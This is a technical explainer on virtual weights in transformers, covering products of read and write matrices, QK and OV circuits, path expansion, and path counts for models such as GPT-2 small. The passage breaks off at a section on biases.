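# Virtual weights in transformers: multiplying weight matrices along a path, counting the paths, and choosing which to analyse

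## What a virtual weight is

A virtual weight is a number, or a matrix of numbers, that expresses how strongly one part of a transformer reads what an earlier part wrote. The parts of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, communicate by adding vectors to a shared running total. Because that total is a sum, a researcher can multiply the matrix through which one part writes by the matrix through which a later part reads. The product links the two parts directly, however many layers lie between them. The weight is called "virtual" because the model neither stores this product nor computes it when it runs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. The paper is an early work of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the algorithm a network carries out from its internal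 numbers.

Most of a transformer's learned matrices are hard to interpret one at a time because their rows or columns refer to coordinates of an internal vector, and those coordinates have no agreed meaning. A product of matrices, however, can connect things a person recognises, such as an input word and an output word. The number of possible products grows exponentially with the number of layers, so researchers have to choose which ones to compute and then test that choice.

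### The parts of a transformer

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that interpretability researchers still use as a standard example, this vector has 768 coordinates. The model keeps one such vector for every token position and updates it layer by layer. The sequence of updated vectors is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything earlier parts of the model have added.

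GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each contains two kinds of component:

- Attention heads, twelve per layer, carry information from one token position to another.
- An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by an input matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the outcome by an output matrix. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the layer's neurons, and there are usually four times as many neurons as stream coordinates, so 3,072 in GPT-2 small.

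After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the stream vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. Since the final stream vector is a sum and W_U acts on it linearly, the logits are a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them out as one contribution from every head, one from every MLP layer and one from the embedding itself. (Their formulas treat vectors as rows, so their products run in the opposite order to those used here, where vectors are columns.)

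A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying the stream vector by a matrix, and it "writes" by multiplying its internal result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. The stream does no processing itself, and what a component adds stays there unless a later component adds its negative.

### Multiplying a read by a write

Take one token position. Let x₀ be the embedding vector there, and let each earlier MLP layer have neuron activations a and output matrix W_O. A later layer with input matrix W_I then receives

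W_I x = W_I x₀ + W_I W_O(1) a(1) + W_I W_O(2) a(2) + …,

with further terms for whatever the attention heads have added. The matrix W_I W_O(1) is the virtual weight matrix from layer 1 to the reader. Each of its entries gives the amount by which one unit of activation in a neuron of layer 1 raises or lowers the input of one neuron in the reading layer. Layers in between contribute terms of their own to the sum, but they do not alter this one. The link from layer 1 to layer 12 therefore has the same form as the link from layer 11 to layer 12. In an ordinary stacked network no such shortcut exists, because the output of each layer has to pass through the nonlinear function of the next before it gets any further.

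A residual stream with three coordinates shows why the product matters. Suppose a neuron adds (1, 1, 0) to the stream when its activation is 1, and two later neurons read from the stream with weights (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The two reading vectors have the same length, and both have weights of size 1 on exactly the coordinates the first neuron writes to. Yet the first reader receives 1 − 1 = 0 and the second receives 1 + 1 = 2. Predicting what a reader receives therefore requires both its reading vector and the writer's vector.

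Now add another writer, with the vector (1, −1, 0). With a row for each reader and a column for each writer, the virtual weight matrix is

| | Writer (1, 1, 0) | Writer (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader (1, −1, 0)** | 0 | 2 |
| **Reader (1, 1, 0)** | 2 | 0 |

Each writing neuron connects to exactly one reading neuron, although all four neurons share the same two coordinates of the stream. The coordinates contain a mixture of the two signals, but the product of the weight matrices separates them.

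The mixture is far denser in real models. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the stream connects 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions in the earlier layers to the same number in the later layers. The neurons' signals therefore have to overlap, which the literature calls superposition. Elhage and colleagues give this overlap as a main reason for analysing the products of weight matrices instead of the stream.

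*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) defines a virtual weight as the reader's input projection times the writer's output projection, whatever the two components are. An MLP layer has one input projection, but an attention head has three, for the query, key and value. An earlier component can therefore reach a head by three routes, with the virtual weights W_Q W_O, W_K W_O and W_V W_O. When the earlier component is also a head, these routes are called Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. The embedding counts as a writer and the unembedding as a reader, so the simplest virtual weight from tokens to tokens is W_U W_E. Each of its entries corresponds to a pair of vocabulary items and gives the amount the current token adds to the logit of a possible next token without passing through any layer.

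These matrices are large. Between two MLP layers of GPT-2 small the product has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million, and there are 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, puts the total at 6.2 × 10⁸ neuron-to-neuron links, in a model with 124 million stored parameters. The links cannot all vary independently, since every one of them is a consequence of the same stored numbers. Each 3,072 × 3,072 matrix also has rank at most 768, because everything in it passes through a stream of 768 coordinates. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can carry.)

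### QK and OV circuits

Some matrices inside an attention head also appear only in pairs. A head in GPT-2 small has query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, each 64 by 768, and a 768 by 64 output matrix W_O.

The head first decides how much each position should draw on each earlier one. For position i it computes the query W_Q x_i, for position j the key W_K x_j, and it takes the dot product of the two. Written out, the score is

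x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j.

The query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, called the head's QK circuit. The head divides the scores by a constant and applies softmax over the permitted positions to get the attention pattern A, whose entry A_ij is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j.

Moving the information is a separate step. The head computes the value W_V x_j at each position, averages the values with the weights A_ij, and multiplies the average by W_O before adding it to the stream. Position i therefore receives

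Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j.

The product W_OV = W_O W_V is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. The QK circuit determines which positions the head attends to by setting the attention pattern A.

Both products are 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64, the width of the head. An OV circuit therefore responds to at most 64 independent directions of the stream, and the remaining 704 or more have no effect on its output. Wang notes that the effective rank of trained heads is often far smaller. Because the rank is low, the two factors store the circuit in 98,304 entries, while the full matrix needs 589,824. No practical implementation multiplies the factors out when the model runs, and Elhage and colleagues call the idea "horribly inefficient". They multiply them for analysis because the separate factors depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates inside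 the head. Any invertible matrix M can change these 64 coordinates, replacing W_V by M W_V and W_O by W_O M⁻¹. This changes both stored matrices but not what the head does.

Tan and colleagues distinguish the QK and OV circuits from virtual weights in the narrow sense, because each circuit lies within a single head while a virtual weight connects two components. Longer products combine the two. For example, W_U W_OV W_E maps a token to the logits through the embedding, one head and the unembedding.

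### Rotating the residual stream

The same arbitrariness affects the residual stream as a whole. Choose any rotation R of the 768-dimensional space and apply it to every stream vector, so that x becomes Rx. To compensate, replace each reading matrix W_I by W_I Rᵀ and each writing matrix W_O by R W_O. Because RᵀR is the identity matrix, every reader gets the input it had before:

(W_I Rᵀ)(R W_O) = W_I W_O.

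In the three-coordinate example, rotating the vectors by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two axes changes the writer (1, 1, 0) to (0, √2, 0), the reader (1, −1, 0) to (√2, 0, 0), and the reader (1, 1, 0) to (0, √2, 0). All three vectors have new coordinates, but the readers' dot products with the writer are still 0 and 2.

The argument needs the rotation to cancel before anything nonlinear happens, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that it does for a general block with an arbitrary nonlinear function in the middle. The embedding, all the layers and the output matrix must also share the same rotation R, or the model's function changes, as *ARO* (2026) stresses. *SliceGPT* (2024) states the result as a theorem for transformers that use RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, and uses it to shrink models. The older LayerNorm singles out one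 direction of the stream, so a researcher has to rewrite LayerNorm before the theorem applies.

Some products do depend on the choice of axes for the stream. The OV circuit begins and ends in the stream, so changing the axes turns it into R W_OV Rᵀ and changes its individual entries. The products that stay the same are those whose ends both lie outside the stream, at tokens, logits or neurons. The axes at those ends also have meanings of their own. For example, a neuron's nonlinear function acts only on that neuron's value, so mixing neurons would change the computation. Each entry of a neuron-to-neuron virtual weight matrix therefore links two specific neurons, whereas an entry of W_I or W_O links a neuron to an arbitrary axis of the stream.

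Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a trained model. The model used a form of normalisation that treats all axes alike, and they multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that touches the stream. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02 before the rotation and rose by less than the variation between training runs with different random seeds. They ran the experiment because between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their baseline model took extreme values, and no coordinate should stand out if the axes are arbitrary. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update of each stored number separately and so favours the axes in which the numbers are stored. Trained models can thus have conspicuous coordinates that the architecture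 does not require, but this does not affect the algebra of the products, which holds for any weights.

### Capacity and use

The table compares a virtual weight with three other transformer quantities that are easily confused with it, and gives the size of each for GPT-2 small and a text of n tokens.

| Quantity | Example | Size | Changes with the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | MLP output matrix W_O | 768 × 3,072 | No |
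| Virtual weights | W_I W_O between two MLP layers | 3,072 × 3,072 | No |
| Activations | Neuron values in one MLP layer | n × 3,072 | Yes |
| Attention pattern | A for one head | n × n | Yes |

Some papers that trace a model's computation for a single prompt use "virtual weight" for a quantity that depends on the input. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a virtual weight is a local derivative, the rate at which the input to one learned unit changes with the activation of another. It is calculated through a frozen Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that relates an earlier state of the stream to a later one, and it can include the effect of attention on that particular prompt. In what follows, "virtual weight" means only a product of learned matrices.

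A virtual weight gives the push that the reader would receive for each unit of the writer's activation. In models with normalisation layers, this holds up to a scaling factor that varies with the input. Wang describes a map of such products as one of "potential connectivity, not traffic". The virtual weight does not show whether the writer is active on a given text or what else reaches the reader. In the example above, a third neuron might add (−1, −1, 0) whenever the writer is active, and the two contributions would then cancel at the reader with virtual weight 2. Even without such cancellation, the push may have no effect if the rest of the stream has driven the reading neuron far below the level at which it responds.

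Capacity and use are related to some extent. Wang selected pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small whose write and read vectors point in similar or opposite directions (absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5) and recorded their activations on ordinary text. The median absolute correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is good evidence that strong links are not just leftovers from training, but the correlation doesn't show whether one neuron drives the other or both respond to the same thing.

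Many other large virtual weights have no evident function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* mentions an earlier finding that many virtual weights in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku connected learned units that were never active together across millions of tokens. The paper itself studies a one-layer transformer without normalisation, so the products are exact. In that model, the largest virtual weight on the direct route from the token "IN" to the logits is for "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The weight raises the logit for "utions" every time "IN" appears, but contributions along other routes normally outweigh it.

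### Where the idea came from

Elhage and colleagues write that most of their mathematical observations are not new, and that others had noted many of them explicitly or implicitly. Their most striking example is a paper by Dong and colleagues on what self-attention networks can express, which had already followed individual paths through the network and found the same structure for the logits. They also mention Shazeer and colleagues, who had described multi-head attention in an equivalent notation. They regard their own contribution as using this way of writing a transformer to find out what a particular trained model does. The first step is to rewrite the whole model, not just the link between two of its layers, as a sum of such products.

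## Writing a model as a sum of paths and counting them

Path expansion rewrites a transformer as a sum with one term for every path from the input tokens to the logits. The model runs layer by layer, so it is naturally written as a product with one factor per layer. Multiplying out the brackets turns that product into a sum, just as (1 + a)(1 + b) becomes 1 + a + b + ab. Each term contains one product of weight matrices, a virtual weight matrix linking tokens to logits.

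Elhage and colleagues do this for attention-only models, which have no MLP layers. They also leave out normalisation and biases. (A model without biases can imitate one that has them, given a stream coordinate that always equals one.)

### From a product to a sum

Write A ⊗ W_OV for the action of an attention head on the stream, where A mixes the positions and W_OV multiplies each vector. Mixing positions does not interfere with multiplying vectors, so one such operation followed by another gives

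(A₂ ⊗ W₂)(A₁ ⊗ W₁) = (A₂A₁) ⊗ (W₂W₁).

Let Id stand for the identity, which changes nothing. A model with one layer of heads h is then

(Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A(h) ⊗ W_OV(h)) · (Id ⊗ W_E),

applied to the tokens. The Id in the middle bracket is the residual stream carrying the embedding past the layer. Multiplying out gives

Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A(h) ⊗ (W_U W_OV(h) W_E).

The term W_U W_E, called the direct path, links the current token straight to the logits. Each head adds one more term, in which A(h) determines which positions information comes from and W_U W_OV(h) W_E determines how a token at those positions affects the logits.

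A second layer adds another bracket. With h₁ running over the heads of layer 1 and h₂ over those of layer 2, the expansion has these terms:

- the direct path, Id ⊗ W_U W_E;
- one term for each head of either layer, A(h) ⊗ (W_U W_OV(h) W_E);
- one term for each pair of heads, (A(h₂)A(h₁)) ⊗ (W_U W_OV(h₂) W_OV(h₁) W_E).

Elhage and colleagues call each of these new pairs a virtual attention head because, like an ordinary head, it has an attention pattern, A(h₂)A(h₁), and an OV circuit, W_OV(h₂)W_OV(h₁). The product of the two patterns is a valid attention pattern, since its entries are never negative and each row adds up to 1. Virtual attention heads arise from V-composition, in which the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved. Q- and K-composition do not produce them, because there the earlier head affects where the later one attends.

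A stream with a single coordinate is enough to show all of this. Take three tokens with embeddings a, b and c, and one head per layer. Both heads attend only to the previous token. The head in layer 1 multiplies what it finds by 2 and the head in layer 2 multiplies it by 3. After layer 1, position 2 holds b + 2a and position 3 holds c + 2b. After layer 2, position 3 holds

(c + 2b) + 3(b + 2a) = c + 2b + 3b + 6a.

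Each of the four paths contributes one term. The virtual head contributes 6a, which comes from two tokens back, although neither head attends to that token. Elhage and colleagues often see heads that attend to the previous token, but not heads that attend two tokens back. They suggest that virtual heads may already supply whatever is useful about that position.

### Frozen attention patterns

An attention-only model is not a linear function of its tokens, because each attention pattern depends on the text through the scores and the softmax. Elhage and colleagues make the model linear with a thought experiment in which it runs twice. A researcher records every head's attention pattern on the first run, then substitutes the recorded patterns for the ones the heads would compute on the second.

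With the attention patterns frozen, every layer is a linear map, so multiplying out the brackets involves no approximation. Because the frozen patterns are the ones the model used on that text, the terms add up to the logits it produced, apart from rounding. For a different text, the researcher has to record the patterns again, but the weight products in the terms stay the same.

The sum is exact only for the recorded text. In the example above, the frozen expansion implies that raising a by 1 raises the result at position 3 by 6. In a real model, changing the first token might also change where the heads attend, which the frozen sum leaves out. Frozen patterns show how information moved, given where each head attended. Explaining why a head attended there requires expanding its attention scores.

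### Expanding an attention score

A second-layer head compares position i with position j through the score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Both stream vectors now contain the output of layer 1. If e_i is the embedding at position i, then

x_i = e_i + Σ_h Σ_m A_im(h) W_OV(h) e_m,

and x_j has the same form. Inserting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives four groups of terms:

| Layer-1 heads that contribute | Matrix between the embeddings | Number of terms |
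|---|---|---|
| None | W_QK | 1 |
| One, on the query side | W_OV(h)ᵀ W_QK | H |
| One, on the key side | W_QK W_OV(h) | H |
| One on each side | W_OV(h)ᵀ W_QK W_OV(h′) | H² |

Terms with a head only on the query side are Q-composition, and terms with a head only on the key side are K-composition. If the layer-1 head on the key side attends to the previous token, its term compares the token at position i with the token just before position j. A layer-1 head cannot make that comparison, because its score only applies W_QK to the embeddings at positions i and j.

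In the last group, h and h′ may be the same head. Wang proves that the term is then bounded by that head's two one-sided terms, and therefore does not include it separately in the map of connections.

With 12 heads per layer, the score has 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms, which is (1 + 12)². For a head in layer l, the stream on each side is a sum over all (1 + H)^(l−1) paths through the l − 1 layers below. The score multiplies these two sums, so it has (1 + H)^(2(l−1)) terms. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, this is 13²², or about 3.2 × 10²⁴. This count treats the patterns of all earlier heads as frozen, although each of those heads has its own expanded score.

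### How many paths there are

At each layer, a path to the logits either passes through one of the H heads or skips the layer. This gives 1 + H options per layer, so a model with L layers has (1 + H)^L paths. The order of a path is the number of heads it passes through. For a path of order k, there are C(L,k) ways to choose the layers in which it uses a head and H choices of head in each, so there are C(L,k)H^k such paths.

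Two layers of 12 heads give 1 direct path, 24 paths through single heads and 144 through virtual heads, for a total of 169. A second-layer score has the same number of terms because both calculations multiply two sums of 13 terms.

The next table applies the formulas to the attention layers of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads.

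| Order of path | Formula | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct path) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (single heads) | LH | 144 | 1,024 |
| 2 (pairs) | C(L,2)H² | 9,504 | 507,904 |
| 3 (triples) | C(L,3)H³ | 380,160 | 162,529,280 |
| L (a head in every layer) | H^L | 8.9 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ |
| All orders | (1 + H)^L | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 3.9 × 10⁴⁸ |

Most paths are long. In GPT-2 small, a path passes through about 11 heads on average, because twelve of the thirteen options at each layer go through a head and only one skips the layer. About one path in 60 million has order three or less.

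Depth and width have similar effects on the number of paths of a fixed order k, but different effects on the total. The number of order-k paths grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of layers, L, and exactly as the k-th power of the number of heads per layer, H, so doubling either one multiplies the number of pairs by about four. The total is exponential in L but only polynomial in H, with degree L. Doubling the depth of GPT-2 small would square the total, from 2.3 × 10¹³ to 5.4 × 10²⁶, while doubling the heads per layer would multiply it by about 2,600.

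The number of paths also depends on what counts as a step. If each attention layer is a single block, a path either goes through it or skips it, so 12 layers give 2¹² = 4,096 paths. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) writes out this coarser version for residual networks with L linear blocks, where the expansion into 2^L paths is exact.

### Where the multiplication has to stop

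The expansion relies on the fact that applying a linear map to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. Softmax does not have this property. Suppose a head gives two positions equal scores, so that each receives 0.50 of its attention. If one term of the expanded score then adds 1 to the second position's score, that position's share rises to 0.73. If another term adds 1 more, the share rises to 0.88. The two terms are the same size, but the first raises the share by 0.23 and the second by 0.15. Adding them in the opposite order would swap these effects, so no fixed amount of attention belongs to each term.

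The scores and the logits are expanded separately, because substituting the expanded scores into the logits would require splitting the softmax across the terms of a sum. Each score can be written as a sum before the softmax is applied, and the resulting attention pattern then enters the logits as a single frozen factor.

An MLP layer raises the same difficulty at every neuron. Take the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If one path brings 3 to a neuron and another brings −2, the neuron outputs 1. Applying ReLU to each path separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GELU, which Elhage and colleagues give as the reason they can expand attention layers into paths but not MLP layers.

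They can still expand on either side of the activation function. In a one-layer model, the input to the neurons is

W_I W_E + Σ_h A(h) ⊗ (W_I W_OV(h) W_E),

applied to the tokens. This is the earlier expansion with the neurons' input matrix W_I in place of W_U. On the output side, W_U W_O gives the effect of each neuron's activation on the logits. In deeper models, exact expansions run from one set of neurons to the next. Between a neuron in layer 1 of GPT-2 small and a neuron in layer 5 lie four layers of attention, so 13⁴ = 28,561 paths connect the two through heads alone. With frozen patterns, each of these contributes a definite amount to the later neuron's input. What the MLP layers in between contribute has to start again from their own activations.

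Routes that pass through MLP layers can still be counted, but they are routes in a graph, not terms in a sum. GPT-2 applies attention first and the MLP afterwards, so at every layer a route has 13 choices at the attention step and then 2 at the MLP. That gives 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ routes, if each MLP layer counts as one component. Some models, such as the Pythia family of open research models, run attention and the MLP in parallel from the same input. A route can then use a head or the MLP in a given layer, but not both, so a model of the same shape would have 14¹², or about 5.7 × 10¹³ routes.

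*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes three equivalent ways to draw such a graph. The residual view follows the layers in order. In the factorized view, each component has an edge from every earlier one, which isolates direct interactions. The treeified view shows every route from input to output separately. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), the output in the factorized graph has one incoming edge from each head, each MLP layer and the embedding, for a total of 157 in GPT-2 small.

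*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes how to construct the treeified graph. When several later components use the same output, the procedure gives each one its own copy of the whole part of the network that produced it. Every route then begins at its own copy of the input, so a researcher can change the input along one route without changing the others. The outputs of the routes still don't add up to the model's output, because there may be an activation function wherever routes meet. The graph also grows exponentially with depth, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* omits treeified experiments because they are often intractable.

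The algebra can be continued through nonlinear blocks, but the resulting sum is either infinite or leaves a remainder. In *On residual network depth*, Dherin and Munn (2025) expand a network of n blocks as a series. Each second-order term contains the derivative of a later block multiplied by the output of an earlier one, and the higher orders involve higher derivatives, so the series is infinite. Chen and colleagues use jets, which generalise Taylor series, to obtain a finite set of paths plus a remainder, which they warn does not in general vanish, however many orders one includes. For linear blocks, both approaches reduce to the exact sum.

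Dherin and Munn argue that, without normalisation, the growing number of terms makes the output of a deep network explode. By multiplying every block's output by 1/n to compensate, they trained networks of thousands of layers without normalisation. However, a factor of 1/√n gave better accuracy, and training was still stable. This weaker factor would not stop the growth if all the terms pointed the same way. Presumably many of them partly cancel, so the number of paths alone is a poor guide to the size of their sum.

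### Paths, pairs and matrix entries

Large numbers appear throughout the literature on virtual weights, and they do not all count the same thing. For GPT-2 small the main ones are:

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Pairs of an earlier and a later head | 9,504 |
| Links between heads, with Q-, K- and V-composition counted separately | 28,512 |
| Links between all components, with each neuron as a component | 6.33 × 10⁸ |
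| Paths from tokens to logits through heads only | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| Routes through heads and MLP layers | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Terms in the attention score of a last-layer head | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |

The numbers in the second and third rows come from Wang, who also counts the embeddings and the unembedding as components. For Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads like Llama-3.1-8B, Wang counts 1,523,712 links between heads, three times the 507,904 pairs in the earlier table.

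The number of pairs grows only with the square of the depth, because each pair has two components whatever lies between them, so it is feasible to examine every pair. Wang's program scores all the links in GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. No comparable program could list all the paths in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

Each pair or path is also a whole matrix. The OV circuit of a virtual head in GPT-2 small has about 2.5 billion entries when extended to the vocabulary at both ends. The 9,504 virtual heads of order two would then have about 2.4 × 10¹³ entries in total, which is close to the number of all paths in the model only by coincidence.

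### Whether the paths are independent

The idea of a network as a collection of paths is older than the transformer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image-recognition networks in which a connection bypasses every block. Data can enter a block or go round it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Their main example had 54 blocks and hence about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution centred on n/2, and more than 95% of the paths in that network pass through 19 to 35 blocks. (With twelve heads per layer, the same distribution shifts towards the full depth.)

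Deleting a block removes half the paths. Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from the trained network and found almost no change in error, except at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any layer of VGG, which has no bypasses, reduced performance to chance. When they removed ten blocks at random, only one path in 1,024 survived, yet the error was around 0.2. They concluded that the paths do not depend strongly on each other and that the network behaves like an ensemble, a group of separate models whose outputs are combined.

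Path length helps explain this. Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, reaches the input along paths of each length. It fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks in the path, and paths longer than about 20 blocks contributed very little, even though most paths are that long. This is good evidence that a large group of paths can be unimportant. However, the experiment measured gradients during training, not what long paths contribute to a finished model's output.

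The paths in these networks are not additive terms either, because the blocks are nonlinear. Veit and colleagues write the output of three blocks as nested functions, in which the third block acts on a sum that includes the output of the second. Chen and colleagues point out that the forward computation splits directly into a number of terms that grows only linearly with depth, and that the exponential expansion holds for the gradients. Deleting a block therefore changes the input to every later block, as well as removing half of the paths.

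For self-attention, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, derived a decomposition that is a true sum. Without bypasses, every path passes through a head in every layer, so there are H^L paths. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) proves the same formula for its multi-head networks. Bypasses add shorter paths, giving C(L,k)H^k paths of length k, as in the count above. All the biases together contribute one fixed term, however many layers and heads there are.

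Dong and colleagues used the decomposition to explain why attention needs the bypasses. A head replaces each vector with a weighted average of vectors from different positions, and repeated averaging makes the vectors alike. They proved that, under a bound on the weights, a network of only attention layers converges doubly exponentially with depth to a state where every position holds the same vector. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but each path loses its information faster than that. With bypasses, the direct path always carries the original vectors through.

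Dong and colleagues also tested paths of different lengths in small trained models, on three tasks: memorising random labels, sorting letters and finding which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. The models had six layers of two or three heads, which gives 729 or 4,096 paths. They picked random paths of a given length and made predictions from the sum of their outputs alone. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. So in these small models, the predictions depended mostly on short paths. But the test would miss a long path that corrects the output of a shorter one, since such a path has no predictive value alone.

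Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory*, constructed an example of this kind. They trained a network with two layers of two heads each, which makes four paths without bypasses, to classify noisy sequences. One path on its own reached about 94% accuracy, while each of the other three was at chance. When combined with the good path, one of those three improved the result by helping to remove noise, and the other two made the result worse. Ranking the paths by their separate accuracy would not have distinguished these three.

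Their theory explains how such combinations arise. It treats the query and key matrices as given and works out what the network predicts after learning its other weights from examples. The average prediction for a new input depends on the training labels and on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. For inputs x and x′ the kernel is

K(x, x′) = (1/H^L) Σ_π Σ_π′ U(π, π′) C(π, π′),

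where π and π′ each run over all H^L paths. C(π, π′) measures the similarity between what path π collects from x and what path π′ collects from x′. U(π, π′) is the average overlap between the two paths' products of learned weights. The unit of the predictor is therefore a pair of paths. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, only pairs of a path with itself remain, all with equal weight. Networks of finite width can weight the pairs according to the task and use the cross-terms between different paths.

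The theory was also useful for a network trained in the ordinary way. Tiberi and colleagues scored each head by summing the absolute values of U over all pairs of paths that pass through it. In an image classifier with two layers of four heads each, removing the two lowest-scoring heads, which held 25% of the parameters, reduced accuracy only marginally. However, the model is simpler than a transformer. It has no MLP layers or bypasses, and every head computes its attention from the original input, so Q- and K-composition cannot occur.

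The paths also depend on each other for a more basic reason, because they reuse the same matrices. In the three-token example, the contributions were 2b, 3b and 6a, where the 6 is 2 × 3. Changing the first head's multiplier from 2 to 4 therefore also changes the virtual head's contribution from 6a to 12a. The 6 cannot change unless the 2 or the 3 does. In GPT-2 small, each head lies on one in thirteen paths, or about 1.8 × 10¹² of them. Tiberi and colleagues note that the number of parameters grows linearly with depth, while the number of paths grows exponentially.

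Elhage and colleagues write that the terms of an expansion can be reasoned about independently, by which they mean that the terms add up. For a recorded text, a researcher can calculate one term without calculating the others. But training cannot set each term separately, and deleting a head removes every path through it. A virtual head isn't stored anywhere in the model's activations, so removing only its term takes a special procedure.

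### Room for small tasks

Elhage and colleagues give two reasons to expect virtual attention heads to matter in large models. One is that they can do things that may be difficult for a single head. For example, if one head attends to the previous clause and another to the subject of a clause, together they can attend to the subject of the previous clause.

The other reason is that many useful jobs need much less than an ordinary head, which has its own attention pattern and, in GPT-2 small, 64 dimensions for carrying information. Elhage and colleagues mention using earlier pronouns to tell whether a text is in the first, second or third person, and tense markers to tell whether it is set in the past, present or future. Person or tense could fit in a few dimensions, so using a full head for either would be wasteful. GPT-2 small has only 144 ordinary heads but 9,504 virtual heads of order two,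 and the number of virtual heads of order three grows with the cube of the depth. A model might therefore predict better by using combinations of heads it already has for other purposes to do small jobs.

Virtual heads are not independent, because they share matrices. Every head in GPT-2 small belongs to 132 pairs, one with each head in the other layers, and it has the same attention pattern in all of them. A virtual head can serve a small task only if the product of its two patterns happens to attend to a useful position, or if training shapes one of the patterns for that purpose and makes the head somewhat worse at its other work. The OV circuits are less constrained. A head can write to a few directions that one particular later head reads and most others do not, and then only that pair has a large product. The 9,504 pairs are an upper limit on the number of extra units of order two, and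 the number a model can use separately is probably much smaller. Elhage and colleagues present their argument as speculation about larger models. In the small two-layer model they analysed, virtual heads contributed little.

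## Computing the products correctly

Most mistakes in multiplying out a virtual weight cause no error message. The QK and OV circuits of GPT-2 small are all 768 by 768, so they multiply in any order, with or without a transpose. A reliable calculation has five steps:

1. Decide whether vectors are columns or rows.
2. Fold the biases and the fixed parts of layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights.
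3. Choose a path and write down its matrices in order.
4. Multiply them, starting at the narrowest point of the chain.
5. Check the result against the model's forward pass, its ordinary run on a text.

### Rows and columns

The formulas so far use column vectors, with matrices multiplying from the left. Most code uses row vectors, as does *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of the links between attention heads. A row vector x passing through a head becomes x W_V W_O, so the matrices appear in the order they are applied. Each stored matrix is the transpose of its counterpart in the column convention. W_Q, for example, is 768 by 64 instead of 64 by 768.

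With w for the earlier head, which writes, and r for the later head, which reads, the products are:

| | Column vectors | Row vectors |
|---|---|---|
| QK circuit | W_Qᵀ W_K | W_Q W_Kᵀ |
| OV circuit | W_O W_V | W_V W_O |
| Q-composition | W_QK(r)ᵀ W_OV(w) | W_OV(w) W_QK(r) |
| K-composition | W_QK(r) W_OV(w) | W_OV(w) W_QK(r)ᵀ |
| V-composition | W_OV(r) W_OV(w) | W_OV(w) W_OV(r) |

The QK circuit is the same matrix whether vectors are rows or columns, with the query on the left and the key on the right, but the OV circuit is transposed when the convention changes. So Q-composition needs an extra transpose when vectors are columns, and K-composition needs one when they are rows. Code that omits this transpose computes the other kind of composition and mislabels the result.

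Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and W_QK = [[0,1],[0,0]], so the attention score is the query position's first coordinate times the key position's second coordinate. Suppose also that the earlier head has W_OV = [[0,0],[0,1]], so it writes only to the second coordinate. It can then affect the later head's keys but not its queries. The K-composition product W_QK W_OV is [[0,1],[0,0]], and the Q-composition product W_QKᵀ W_OV is zero. Omitting the transpose from the Q-composition product would make it nonzero, even though there is no Q-composition.

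Wang uses a third arrangement, in which vectors are columns but all four of a head's matrices are stored as 768 by 64, so W_OV = W_O W_Vᵀ. Whenever Wang's program loads a model, it compares both circuits with those of TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, to catch a wrong transpose.

### Biases

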